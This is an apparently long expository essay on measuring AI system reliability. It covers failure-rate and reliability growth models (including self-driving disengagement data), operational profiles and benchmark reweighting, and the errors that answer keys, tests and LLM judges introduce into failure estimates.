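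λ(t) = λ_1(t)p_1 + λ_2(t)p_2 + … + λ_k(t)p_k

Suppose a delivery robot meets heavy rain five times per 1,000 hours and fails 2% of those times. It also meets an unfamiliar object once per 1,000 hours and fails 10% of those times. Each situation contributes 0.1 failures per 1,000 hours, for a total of 0.2. Engineers then retrain the robot on more objects. This cuts its failure rate with unfamiliar objects from 10% to 5%, as intended, but its failure rate in rain rises from 2% to 4%. The total is now 0.25 failures per 1,000 hours, 25% more than before the retraining.

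Writing out the sum is useful because an engineer who tracked only failures caused by unfamiliar objects would call this retraining a success. But using the formula requires estimating every term, and the data for that are scarce. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Min, Song and colleagues, 2024) restates the model and adds that AI reliability research needs more sophisticated models and more test data.

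### Growth models and California's test vehicles

Self-driving cars are an exception to the shortage of data, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every disengagement, which is when the car leaves autonomous mode and the test driver takes over. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) fitted growth models to four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019. The self-driving example in ISO/IEC's outline is based on this study.

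They modelled the disengagement rate of car i on day t as

λ_i(t) = λ_0(t) × x_i(t)

where x_i(t) is the car's mileage that day, in thousands of miles, and λ_0(t) is a rate per 1,000 miles shared by all of the company's cars. A growth model supplies the shape of λ_0. The researchers also checked whether some cars disengaged more often than their mileage explained, and found little sign of it.

They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises by two points for each parameter. Lower scores are better, and by a common rule of thumb, a gap of less than two points is too small to choose between models. The last two columns below show differences between their published scores.

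| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Best growth model | Lead over next growth model | Spline's lead over best growth model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 2,710,000 | 224 | 12,100 | Gompertz | 0.08 | 13.5 |
| Cruise | 1,279,000 | 154 | 8,300 | Gompertz | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 4,400 | Weibull | 1.1 | 19.0 |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 1,700 | Musa-Okumoto | 1.7 | −1.1 |

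The best-scoring model differed between fleets, but its lead was always less than two points. For Waymo, the Gompertz and Musa-Okumoto models practically tied. For Zoox, the Musa-Okumoto model scored best because it has two parameters instead of three, and the fitted model is just a constant rate of about 0.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles, with no reliability growth.

The spline, a flexible curve that assumes no theory of repair, fit the data much better than any growth model for Waymo and Pony AI. Hong and colleagues still found the growth models statistically acceptable for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, because their curves stayed inside the spline's 95% confidence band. The spline describes only the two years of data and doesn't provide the forecasts that growth models are meant to produce.

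The forecasts are hard to believe because the Gompertz curve levels off, which allows only a finite number of failures. With the values fitted for Waymo, a car that drove 1,000 miles every day would have about 60 disengagements in the two years of the study and only about 26 more after that, however long it kept driving. A limit like this might make sense for a program with a fixed set of bugs in an unchanging environment, but roads, traffic and the driving software all keep changing.

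Even the direction of the trend in disengagement rates is uncertain for Waymo, the company with the most data. Hong and colleagues found falling rates at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI. Hong later returned to the same records with Pan and Xie and fitted a simpler model to each company's monthly totals (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*). Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month, but its disengagements were clustered, with about twice the variance of a Poisson process. After allowing for that, the researchers couldn't distinguish Waymo's trend from no change, and they recommend continued monitoring rather than reporting progress. The declines at Cruise (about 7% a month) and Pony AI (about 14%) were still distinguishable from no change after the same correction, and Zoox's rate stayed flat.

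Pony AI's disengagement records need cautious interpretation, because in the first 200 days all of the disengagements came from two cars driving only about ten miles a day. The records also leave out speed and road type, so a move to easier routes would look the same as better software. Disengagements also depend partly on the test driver, so the count misses dangerous behaviour that the driver did not step in to stop.

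Growth models can be extended to cover setbacks. Pan and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Faddi and colleagues, who attacked an image classifier with altered images while retraining it. The classifier's accuracy could fall and then recover, so the experimenters added the strength and mix of the attacks to a growth model and described the falls and recoveries with a separate equation. They chose the attacks and knew their strength, but a company forecasting failures in ordinary use would also have to predict the disturbances. The experiment's data are now in DR-AIR, a public repository that Zheng, Clark and colleagues set up because companies keep most reliability data to themselves (*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, 2025).

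### Why knowledge of the design doesn't carry over

Testing alone can't show that a flight control system meets aviation's requirement, yet regulators certify airliners that have proved very safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, attribute this to knowledge of the design. Engineers work out what could go wrong and write requirements to prevent it. They then show that the program meets those requirements and that nothing else in it can do harm. This gives them confidence, before any long test, that the program has few faults or none.

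Such confidence greatly changes the predicted reliability. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that a program has no faults, and it then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another 10,000 hours without failing is at least 96%, whatever constant failure rate it would have if it did have faults. For somebody with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 1,000/11,000, or 9%. Nearly all of the 96% comes from the engineers' initial 95%, so they need good grounds for that figure.

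Bloomfield and Rushby use a rule of thumb that, given this kind of prior confidence, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. They combine it with bootstrapping. An aircraft type may need a billion safe hours over its whole life but only about 100,000 in its first year, and 10,000 hours of testing can support that. The first year's experience then supports the second year, and so on. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that rests on tests and experience alone, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept bootstrapping only where the designers had justified confidence at the start.

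They argue that nobody can have that confidence in a learned component. Training sets the millions or billions of weights that determine its behaviour. Developers hope that a network that works on its training examples will also work on similar ones, but they have no strong method to guarantee it. Choosing the training data carefully gives them only weak control. For example, developers worried about racial bias might remove race from the data, but the network may use zip code as a substitute.

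Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, is one of two lines of research that might be expected to fill the gap. By June 2025, when Bloomfield and Rushby revised their report, researchers had linked some clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts and had found features in language models that correspond to bias. Bloomfield and Rushby thought this was still some way from the understanding they need. I think the kind of claim these findings support is also a problem. Finding a feature for bias shows one way bias can arise, but assurance requires a reason to believe that bias won't arise in some other way.

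The other is formal verification, in which researchers can prove mathematically, for some networks, that no small change to a given image will alter the answer. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, these methods had so far worked only on fairly simple systems, and not on something like a self-driving car's object detector. The proofs would also establish only premise 6, and only for small changes to particular images, so a network that reliably mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post would pass. One group has verified some properties of a system that detects traffic lanes, which suggests that verifying more complex systems is possible in principle, though Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can also detect lanes without machine learning.

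Their own solution is to put as little trust as possible in the learned component and surround it with guards, simpler systems that check its behaviour and step in when necessary. This works well for a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. Conventional navigation software can locate the drone and turn it back at the boundary, so nobody has to measure how reliable the AI pilot is. It works less well for a car, because a guard that checks for pedestrians usually needs machine learning to detect them. A conventional emergency brake avoids this problem but covers only some hazards, and it may brake so abruptly or so often that passengers won't accept it.

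### Keeping the theory, adapting it or working around it

Zhao keeps the concepts of software reliability but wants to rebuild its statistical models. To describe a language model, these have to allow for graded outcomes, unreliable judges and conversations that influence each other. Zhao presents this as a research programme and says nobody has yet validated it as a whole.

Pan and colleagues are more willing to start with the existing methods. They think that an engineer doesn't need new statistics to begin, only new meanings for three old terms:

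- Exposure, the amount of use, becomes miles, hours spent on tasks or calls to a software tool.
- Stress, which for hardware might be heat or vibration, becomes reworded questions, corrupted data or malicious content.
- Repair comes to include retraining, changes of policy and tighter limits on what the system may do.

The vehicle study shows that the new meaning of exposure works. I'm less convinced by the other two. Engineers who test a component in an oven often have a physical law that converts hours at high temperature into years of normal use. No comparable law converts failures on hostile questions into failures on ordinary ones, so these stress tests are better at finding weaknesses than at estimating failure rates. Treating retraining as a repair is reasonable if engineers only compare failure rates before and after it, as Pan and colleagues recommend for systems that modify themselves.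 But using those rates to predict the failure rate after the next retraining has all the problems of the growth model.

How much these approaches disagree in practice depends on the failure rate that must be demonstrated. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing may be enough for AI systems that pose no immediate threat to life, but say that the usual benchmarks don't qualify. So all three approaches allow an airline to show that its chatbot gives a wrong answer in at most one conversation in 1,000 by freezing the chatbot, sampling real conversations and counting the failures.

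Testing for a target of one failure in a billion would take far too long, and there is no design knowledge to make up for the missing test evidence. Zhao says the right conclusion in such cases may be that the evidence doesn't support the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby would redesign the system so that a conventional guard, rather than the AI, has to meet the target, much as British nuclear plants rely on separate safety mechanisms. Pan and colleagues also want independent controls on what AI agents can do, including permission checks that the agent can't switch off.

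## Operational profiles: how reliability depends on use

When an airline tests its chatbot on a random sample of real conversations, the sample has roughly the right mix of questions automatically. A tester who uses other questions, such as those in a public benchmark, also needs to know the chatbot's operational profile. Formally, this is a probability distribution P over demands, in which P(x) is the chance that the next demand is x. Write f(x) for the chance that the system fails on x. The failure probability per demand is then the average of f, weighted by the profile:

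p = Σ P(x) f(x)

If a program always gives the same output for the same input, f(x) is either 0 or 1. A language model's output is usually partly random, so f(x) can lie in between.

Nobody can list every demand, so in practice testers group them into categories. If category k makes up a share w_k of use, and the system fails on a share p_k of the demands in it, then p = Σ w_k p_k. (A category also lumps together the different ways people word the same request.)

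### One model, two users

Suppose an assistant fails on 1% of translation requests and 20% of requests for spreadsheet formulas. For a translator whose requests are 95% translations and 5% formulas, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 2%. For an accountant whose requests are 5% translations and 95% formulas, it is about 19%. If each sends 20 requests a day, the translator has a 67% chance of a day without a failure, and the accountant has a 1.5% chance.

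Users can also differ in f because they need different things. A summary that leaves out the filing deadlines may be fine for a manager but a failure for a lawyer. Zhao therefore argues that a reliability claim has to state who the users are and what counts as a failure for them.

The table below uses real data from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which tested four language models on two sets of reading questions. BoolQ has yes/no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. The last four columns are calculated from each model's two scores.

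| Model | BoolQ score | RACE-H score | Success per task, 80% BoolQ | Success per task, 20% BoolQ | Five in a row, 80% BoolQ | Five in a row, 20% BoolQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 84% | 62% | 41% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 82.0% | 88% | 83% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 89% | 85% | 55% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 88.3% | 85.9% | 88% | 86% | 52% | 48% |

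With the 80/20 mix, GPT-4o's success rate is 0.8 × 0.909 + 0.2 × 0.552, or 84%, and its chance of five successes in a row is the fifth power of that, 41%. With the mix reversed, the chance of five in a row is 9%. These mixes are illustrative, since nobody measured how often real users ask each kind of question. GPT-4o is also an old model, well behind the current best.

The best model also depends on the mix. GPT-4o has the highest BoolQ score, but Sonnet does better overall once more than about 3% of the questions come from RACE-H. Haiku overtakes Sonnet at about 47%, although the gap between those two is small enough that another sample of questions might reverse it.

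GPT-4o's 55.2% looks suspicious because the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 27 points higher on the same questions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take the low score as a sign that GPT-4o's reasoning is uneven. But elsewhere in the paper, they combine the reading questions with two sets of coding tasks and rank GPT-4o second of the four models, with an expected success rate of at least 80%. Under the same weights, the scores in their table give it about 68%, the lowest of the four. A problem with scoring or answer formats might explain the discrepancy. The example still shows how the mix of tasks affects reliability, but it's weak evidence about GPT-4o itself.

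### Why a benchmark score is not a failure probability

A benchmark also has a profile, which is the share of its tasks in each category. Its score estimates 1 − p for a user whose work has the same mix. GPT-4o would score 73% on a benchmark with equal numbers of BoolQ and RACE-H questions, which is 11 points too low for one of the two users above and 11 points too high for the other.

Benchmark designers seldom choose tasks to match the work people do. Zhao notes that many benchmarks collect difficult tasks to expose weaknesses, which makes them closer to fault-finding tests than to reliability tests. A model may fail many of these tasks and still work well for a user whose requests are easy.

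Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that two earlier statistical methods for evaluating language models, one by Miller and one called HiBayES, implicitly assume that the dataset represents real use. If it doesn't, adding more tasks of the same kind only narrows the error bar around the wrong average.

A tester who knows the user's profile can reweight the results to match it, but this works poorly when the benchmark differs greatly from the user's work. Suppose that only 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks are of a kind that makes up 60% of a user's work. Each of those 10 tasks then needs a weight of 60. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each task, the 1,000 tasks give about as much information as 28 drawn from the user's own work. Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of task that the benchmark leaves out.

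Reweighting also assumes that the benchmark's tasks resemble the user's tasks within each category. Two hospitals may both need a program to find tumours but use different scanners. In a project funded by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a Stanford team evaluated more than 500 image models on three tasks, including cancer classification. The team used five metrics, including accuracy on images like those in training and accuracy on somewhat different ones, such as another hospital's. Almost every change to the training improved only one metric. So a new version that scores better on the vendor's own test images may not be better on a hospital's scans.

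### How HIP-LLM produces a range of reliability

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed HIP-LLM, a method that estimates the chance that a language model will succeed on all of the next n tasks drawn from an operational profile. The assessor has to enter this profile explicitly.

The assessor first sorts the tasks into domains and splits each domain into subdomains. In the paper's experiments, the coding domain consisted of basic Python tasks and data-science tasks, and the reasoning domain consisted of BoolQ and RACE-H. The assessor then runs tests in each subdomain and counts the successes.

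To estimate the success rate in a subdomain, HIP-LLM combines its test results with a prior that all subdomains in the domain share. The prior has an expected success rate μ and a strength ν, which works like a number of imaginary earlier tests. For given values of μ and ν, C successes in N tests lead to an estimate of

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

With μ = 85% and ν = 50, 12 successes in 20 tests give an estimate of 78%, while 600 successes in 1,000 tests give 61%. Both samples have a 60% success rate, but the prior influences the estimate from the smaller one much more. HIP-LLM updates μ and ν using all the results in the domain, so tests in Python can change the estimate for C++. It treats separate domains as independent, so coding results don't affect the estimate for law.

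HIP-LLM then uses the profile to calculate an overall success rate. It multiplies each subdomain's success rate by that subdomain's share of use within its domain and adds up the results, then does the same across domains. The researchers had no usage data, so they set the shares in proportion to dataset size. Reasoning got 85% of the weight and coding 15% because the reading datasets contain more questions.

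Finally, HIP-LLM repeats the calculation with many different priors, because an assessor rarely has good grounds for choosing exactly one. The paper illustrates this with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. If the prior is worth two heads and two tails, the estimated chance of heads is 5/14, or 36%. If it can be worth anything from one to three of each, the estimate ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 29% to 43%. (The paper gives a narrower range, 31% to 38%, which leaves out the most lopsided priors.)

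An assessor might believe that a language model's success rate in a domain is between 80% and 90%, and give that belief the weight of 30 to 100 tests. HIP-LLM computes results for many priors within these limits, 160 per domain in the experiments, and reports the lowest and highest.

The method assumes that each task, which can take several prompts, starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier tasks. This suits somebody who asks a chatbot unrelated questions, but not long conversations that cover several tasks, or agents whose earlier actions affect later ones, and the researchers exclude both. To examine what memory might do, they asked 300 BoolQ questions in a single session. They then repeated their analysis with BoolQ success rates of 94% and 94.5% instead of 91.5%, and the results shifted smoothly. The repeated analysis tests only the effect of a higher success rate, not what happens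 when one failure makes the next more likely.

A more serious limitation is that HIP-LLM's range leaves out uncertainty about the profile, because the main calculations treat the shares of use as known. The choice of prior matters less as test results accumulate. In a simulation with 100 to 1,000 tests per subdomain, different priors gave median success rates between 57.4% and 58.2%. With ten times as many tests, the spread shrank to about 0.1 points. By contrast, reversing the 80/20 mix changes GPT-4o's success rate by 21 points, and more testing does not reduce that difference. The researchers say that an assessor can enter the shares as probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, which would probably improve most assessments more than a wider choice of priors.

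### Dividing a classifier's inputs into cells

Images don't come with convenient categories like "yes/no question". *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the space of possible inputs into small cells to account for classifiers' sensitivity to tiny changes in an image.

They demonstrate the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier sorts points in a unit square into two classes.

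1. Choose the size of the cells. All the points in a cell should have the same correct answer, so a cell has to be smaller than the gap between the classes. The closest two data points from different classes were 0.004013 apart. The researchers made each cell 0.004 wide, which gave a grid of 250 × 250, or 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate how often each cell comes up in use. The researchers place a smooth hump over every data point and add the humps together, a technique called kernel density estimation. A cell's share of use is the height of the resulting surface at its centre, multiplied by its area.
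3. Estimate how often the classifier fails in each cell. The researchers draw random points from the cell and count the wrong answers. Data points in the cell supply the correct answer. If the cell has no data, they use the answer that the classifier itself gives most often there. If it has data from both classes, they assume that the classifier always fails.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of use, and add up the results to get p.

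The estimate of p was 0.49%, but weighting every cell equally would have given 0.30%. The actual estimate is higher because mistakes are most common near the boundary between the classes, which runs through the middle of the square, where most of the data points are.

On ordinary test data, the classifier's error rate was 1.8%, almost four times the estimate. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness to small changes in its input. The treatment of empty cells may also contribute, because if the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method treats the wrong answer as correct and records no failures.

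The published 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. It matches the researchers' formula only if the column labeled "variance" contains standard deviations. If the column does contain variances, the bound should be 0.88%.

The method does not work for images because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in each input. An image of a handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard dataset, has 784 pixels. Dividing each pixel's brightness into just two levels, dark and light, produces 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. Nearly all would be empty, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction.

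Zhao and colleagues work around this by using a neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimating the profile in this smaller space, and testing only the cells that come up most often. For the remaining cells, they suggest either using an average failure rate or cautiously assuming that the classifier always fails. If the tested cells cover 99% of use, the cautious assumption adds one percentage point to p, so the estimate of p can't be lower than one failure in 100.

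Testing is also slow. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the researchers tested 23,000 cells at 6.7 seconds each, or about 43 hours of computing. They estimated p at 23%, compared with an error rate of 8.5% on ordinary test images, and gave no confidence bound.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, get a confidence bound by testing a random sample of small regions around known images. They applied this method to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes and its docking cage, and to a ground robot that reads traffic signs. But the bound accounts only for the randomness in choosing which regions to test. They treat the estimated operational profile as exact, and list learning it from sparse, high-dimensional data as an open problem.

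Even a perfect estimation method would often produce the wrong profile from training data. Dong and colleagues note that developers tend to collect balanced data so that the classifier learns every category well. A robot's training set may contain as many cycle signs as stop signs even if the robot meets ten times as many stop signs. This is fairly easy to fix, because developers can estimate the profile from the robot's raw camera images without labelling them.

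The profile also helps testers find faults. Many testers search for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a classifier gets wrong. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that testers who ignore the profile are likely to waste their budget on examples that are unrealistic or very rare in practice. Fixing those faults would do little for reliability, like fixing the 5,000-year bugs in IBM's software.

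### Where profiles come from

The companies that run language models have the most data on how people use them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT as the most comprehensive source on what different groups use it for. Anthropic publishes regular Economic Index reports on its Claude models. For the January report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, including how complex the task was, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the user wanted help with work, study or personal matters. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) has enough data to show how use varies by the hour, and it separates conversations from requests that other companies' software sends to Claude.

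The mix of tasks can change within months. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that the ten most common tasks made up a smaller share of Claude.ai use in a week in February than in the previous November. Their share fell from 24% to 19%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

The effect of such a change on reliability depends on which tasks replace the old ones. Suppose the model fails on 2% of the ten common tasks and 10% of all others. Then the shift raises p from 8.1% to 8.5%, which few users would notice. If all five points went to a task on which the model fails half the time, p would rise by 2.4 points.

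These studies are limited as operational profiles because they mostly describe the average over a huge number of users, while a hospital needs to know how its own staff use the system. An earlier Anthropic report found that adoption was concentrated in a few regions and, within firms, in a few tasks, so the average may not describe any particular firm well.

The categories are also broad. Coding made up 35% of use in February, The Decoder reports, but that includes both ten-line scripts and changes to a bank's payment system. Because Anthropic doesn't reveal individual conversations, outsiders can learn how common a kind of task is but can't take test tasks from the data.

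An organisation that keeps logs of its own system avoids most of these drawbacks, because it can see what its users ask and rerun their requests as tests. Zhao points out that logs have gaps too. Privacy rules limit what testers can store or link to a particular user, some important groups send very few requests, and only some users report whether an answer was good. For a new product, which has no logs, Dong and colleagues suggest starting with data from similar products, adjusted by experts, and adding simulated data.

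Even a complete log of past requests may contain no examples of a rare task. If a kind of task makes up one in 10,000 requests, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear among 10,000 logged requests. As with the zero-failure bound, if a kind of task never appears in 10,000 randomly drawn requests, a tester can be 95% confident only that it makes up less than about 0.03% of use. The system might fail on that task every time, which could mean as many as three failures in 10,000 requests. So tests based on that log can't support a claim of one failure in 10,000, however well the system does on them.

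### Intervals of plausible profiles

When the data don't justify exact shares, Zhao suggests working with sets or intervals of plausible profiles. The tester finds the highest value of p by giving the categories with the highest failure rates as much weight as the intervals allow, and the lowest value by giving them as little as possible.

Suppose a firm needs a model that succeeds on at least 80% of its reading tasks. It knows only that between 20% and 80% of the tasks will resemble BoolQ and the rest will resemble RACE-H. If the scores in the table are accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 will succeed on 85% to 89% of the tasks, so the firm can accept it without knowing the exact mix. GPT-4o will succeed on 62% to 84%. It meets the requirement only if about 70% or more of the tasks resemble BoolQ, so the firm would have to study its own mix of tasks before choosing GPT-4o.

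I think intervals are a good answer in cases like this, where the decision either is the same across the whole range or depends on one share the firm can measure. But somebody has to justify the intervals. If the firm bases them on last year's requests and its staff then start using the model for contracts, the true mix of requests may fall outside them.

Intervals also cover only the categories that the firm thought of. As a precaution, the firm can add a category for everything else and assume that the model always fails on it. If up to 5% of tasks could fall into this category, Sonnet's worst case drops from 85% to 81%, which still meets the requirement. With a target of 99.9%, the firm would have to show that these other tasks make up less than 0.1% of use. That would take about 3,000 randomly chosen requests without an unfamiliar one, and even then the model could fail on almost none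 of the familiar tasks and still meet the target.

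## Deciding whether an output is a failure

Every estimate so far depends on correctly telling failed tasks from successful ones. Each verdict is itself a measurement, and the oracle that produces it makes errors. When the target is 99.9%, one wrong verdict in 1,000 tasks can decide whether a model meets it.

### The oracle problem

*A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the oracle problem as a situation where a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible to check. Ordinary software has this problem too. For example, nobody can look up the right answer for a program that forecasts the world's population in 2100. According to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022), Weyuker called such systems "non-testable" in 1982.

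Many AI tasks, such as summarising a meeting, also lack a specification to check the output against. Partial oracles, which are checks that don't require the right answer, can still catch some failures. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) names differential and metamorphic testing as the most influential. In differential testing, several programs do the same job and testers treat disagreement as a sign of error, much as Boeing's researchers did when they compared new programs with an older one. In metamorphic testing, testers change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then check for that effect. For example, a program that approves a loan should still approve it if the applicant's income rises and nothing else changes. Neither method detects an error shared by all the outputs being compared, such as the airline chatbot's consistently wrong refund limit.

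### The oracles in use and their errors

Many tests come with an answer key, which a program compares with the system's output, but answer keys contain mistakes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task from tau²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, in which a customer cancels two bookings and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. They cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. The key required the figure 1,628, which included the bookings the customer had asked to cancel, so the agent failed the task.

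For code, the usual oracle is a set of tests that run the code and check what it does. These tests can be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects. The tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. The tests for another task cover three bugs, but the description mentions only one.

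Tests can also be too weak. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for half of the same benchmark and found that about one in five patches that had passed was wrong. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. (A stronger test may also reject some correct work, so 62.2% is not necessarily the true score.)

An agent can pass some checks by doing nothing. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the reference solutions to 24 airline tasks in tau²-bench change nothing in the airline's database. On those tasks, comparing the agent's final database with the reference doesn't distinguish an agent that rightly refused a request from one that never considered it.

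Human raters can judge outputs that no program can check, but they miss errors. Zhao cites an experiment in which participants overlooked some of the errors in language models' answers, particularly on difficult questions. Experts are also often unsure. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers reviewed 58 verdicts that a model had given on coding tasks, and rated 40 correct, 5 wrong and 13 "arguable". If that is typical, more than a fifth of verdicts have no clear right answer, however careful the raters are.

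The cheapest way to judge open-ended outputs is to use another language model. Zhao lists three known biases of such judges: position bias (for instance, favouring whichever answer comes first), verbosity bias (favouring longer answers) and self-preference (favouring their own output). Their accuracy also depends heavily on the material. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The judge was wrong about 2% of the time on films from MovieLens, 8% on Yelp and 22% on Amazon. The true error rates may be higher, because the people who recorded the correct labels saw the judge's verdict on the same form.

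In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) measured how many real problems an automated judge, used as a quality gate, caught in their company's agent, which takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Reviewers who read one batch of test conversations in full found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two. In another batch, of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, and the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

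The judge had flagged many of the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form had headings only for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed nearly every note about a wrong cart or a mishandled confirmation under "brand voice". The gate didn't use these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. The samples are small and come from a single product, but the mistake seems easy to repeat, since a team can measure its judge's accuracy carefully and still base its release decisions on some other signal.

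### How judge error distorts a low failure rate

Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.5% of conversations and a model judges 100,000 of them. The judge misses 10% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the successes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Successes | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 1.4% of outputs as failures, almost three times the true rate, and 69% of those flags are false. False flags outnumber correct ones because the judge wrongly flags 1% of successes, and there are 199 times as many successes as failures.

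This judge overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below about 9% and understates it above that, because missed failures then outnumber false flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same kind of crossover for accuracy scores. Judge error also makes improvements look smaller. If engineers halve the chatbot's failure rate to 0.25%, the reported rate falls only from 1.4% to 1.2%.

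Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Write r for the share of outputs that the judge flags, d for the share of failures it catches, and f for the share of successes it wrongly flags. The flags consist of caught failures and false alarms:

r = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Solving for the true failure rate p gives the version in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

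p = (r − f) / (d − f)

For the chatbot, this is (0.01445 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or 0.5%, which is the correct rate. But the result depends heavily on f, which the tester has to estimate. The table shows the corrected failure rate for different values of f, with the reported rate still at 1.445% and d at 90%.

| False-flag rate | Implied failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 1.06% |
| 1.0% | 0.50% |
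| 1.2% | 0.28% |
| 1.4% | 0.05% |
| 1.5% | −0.06% |

Raising the false-flag rate f from 1.0% to 1.4% cuts the implied failure rate by a factor of ten, and at 1.5% the implied rate is negative, which is impossible. A tester who checks 1,000 successful conversations by hand and finds 10 false flags can be 95% confident only that f is between about 0.5% and 1.8%, a range that includes every value of f in the table.

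Estimating f to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 human-checked successes, and the corrected failure rate is then accurate to about 0.11 points. If people instead checked 38,000 random conversations and counted the failures, their estimate would be accurate to about 0.07 points. So at this failure rate, correcting the judge's results gives a less accurate estimate than ignoring the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another method, PPI++, which starts from the human count and uses the judge to refine it. Here PPI++ would reduce the margin of error only from 0.07 to 0.06 points.

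Using the judge as a filter would take far fewer human verdicts, under 4,500 in total. People could check all 1,445 flagged conversations, which would confirm 450 failures and remove every false flag. They could then check a random 3,000 of the unflagged ones. If they found two failures there, the failure rate for the whole set would be at least 0.45% and, with 95% confidence, below about 0.66%. Like Lee and colleagues' method, this treats the human verdicts as correct.

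The correction has also failed on real data. The recommender study estimated d and f separately for each catalogue, which is sensible when the judge's accuracy varies so much. But only three of the human-checked recommendations for MovieLens were outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. For the coffee agent, Zhang and colleagues couldn't use the correction on the batch with no flags, because a gate that never flags anything has d = f = 0 and the formula then divides zero by zero.

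### What researchers found when they checked benchmarks

The best-documented case of benchmark errors is the airline part of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau²-bench. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluated agents on the other 26 tasks and compared the results with those on the full set.

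Accuracy rose on the clean tasks, and the agents' calibration (the agreement between their stated confidence and their success rate) improved markedly. This makes sense because a wrong answer key makes a justifiably confident agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent is 80% confident on every task and succeeds on 80% of them. If all 24 flawed tasks are scored as failures, its recorded success rate is 42%, so it looks overconfident by 38 percentage points. Consistency between runs didn't reliably improve, perhaps because an agent wrongly scored as failing a task on every run still looks perfectly consistent.

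Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited the same 50 tasks for *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* before they learned of Cuadron's results. Of the 25 tasks they found flawed, nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Although both audits were careful, they disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same job, they caught over 90% of the tasks that the human auditors had flagged, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were on tasks that those auditors considered sound.

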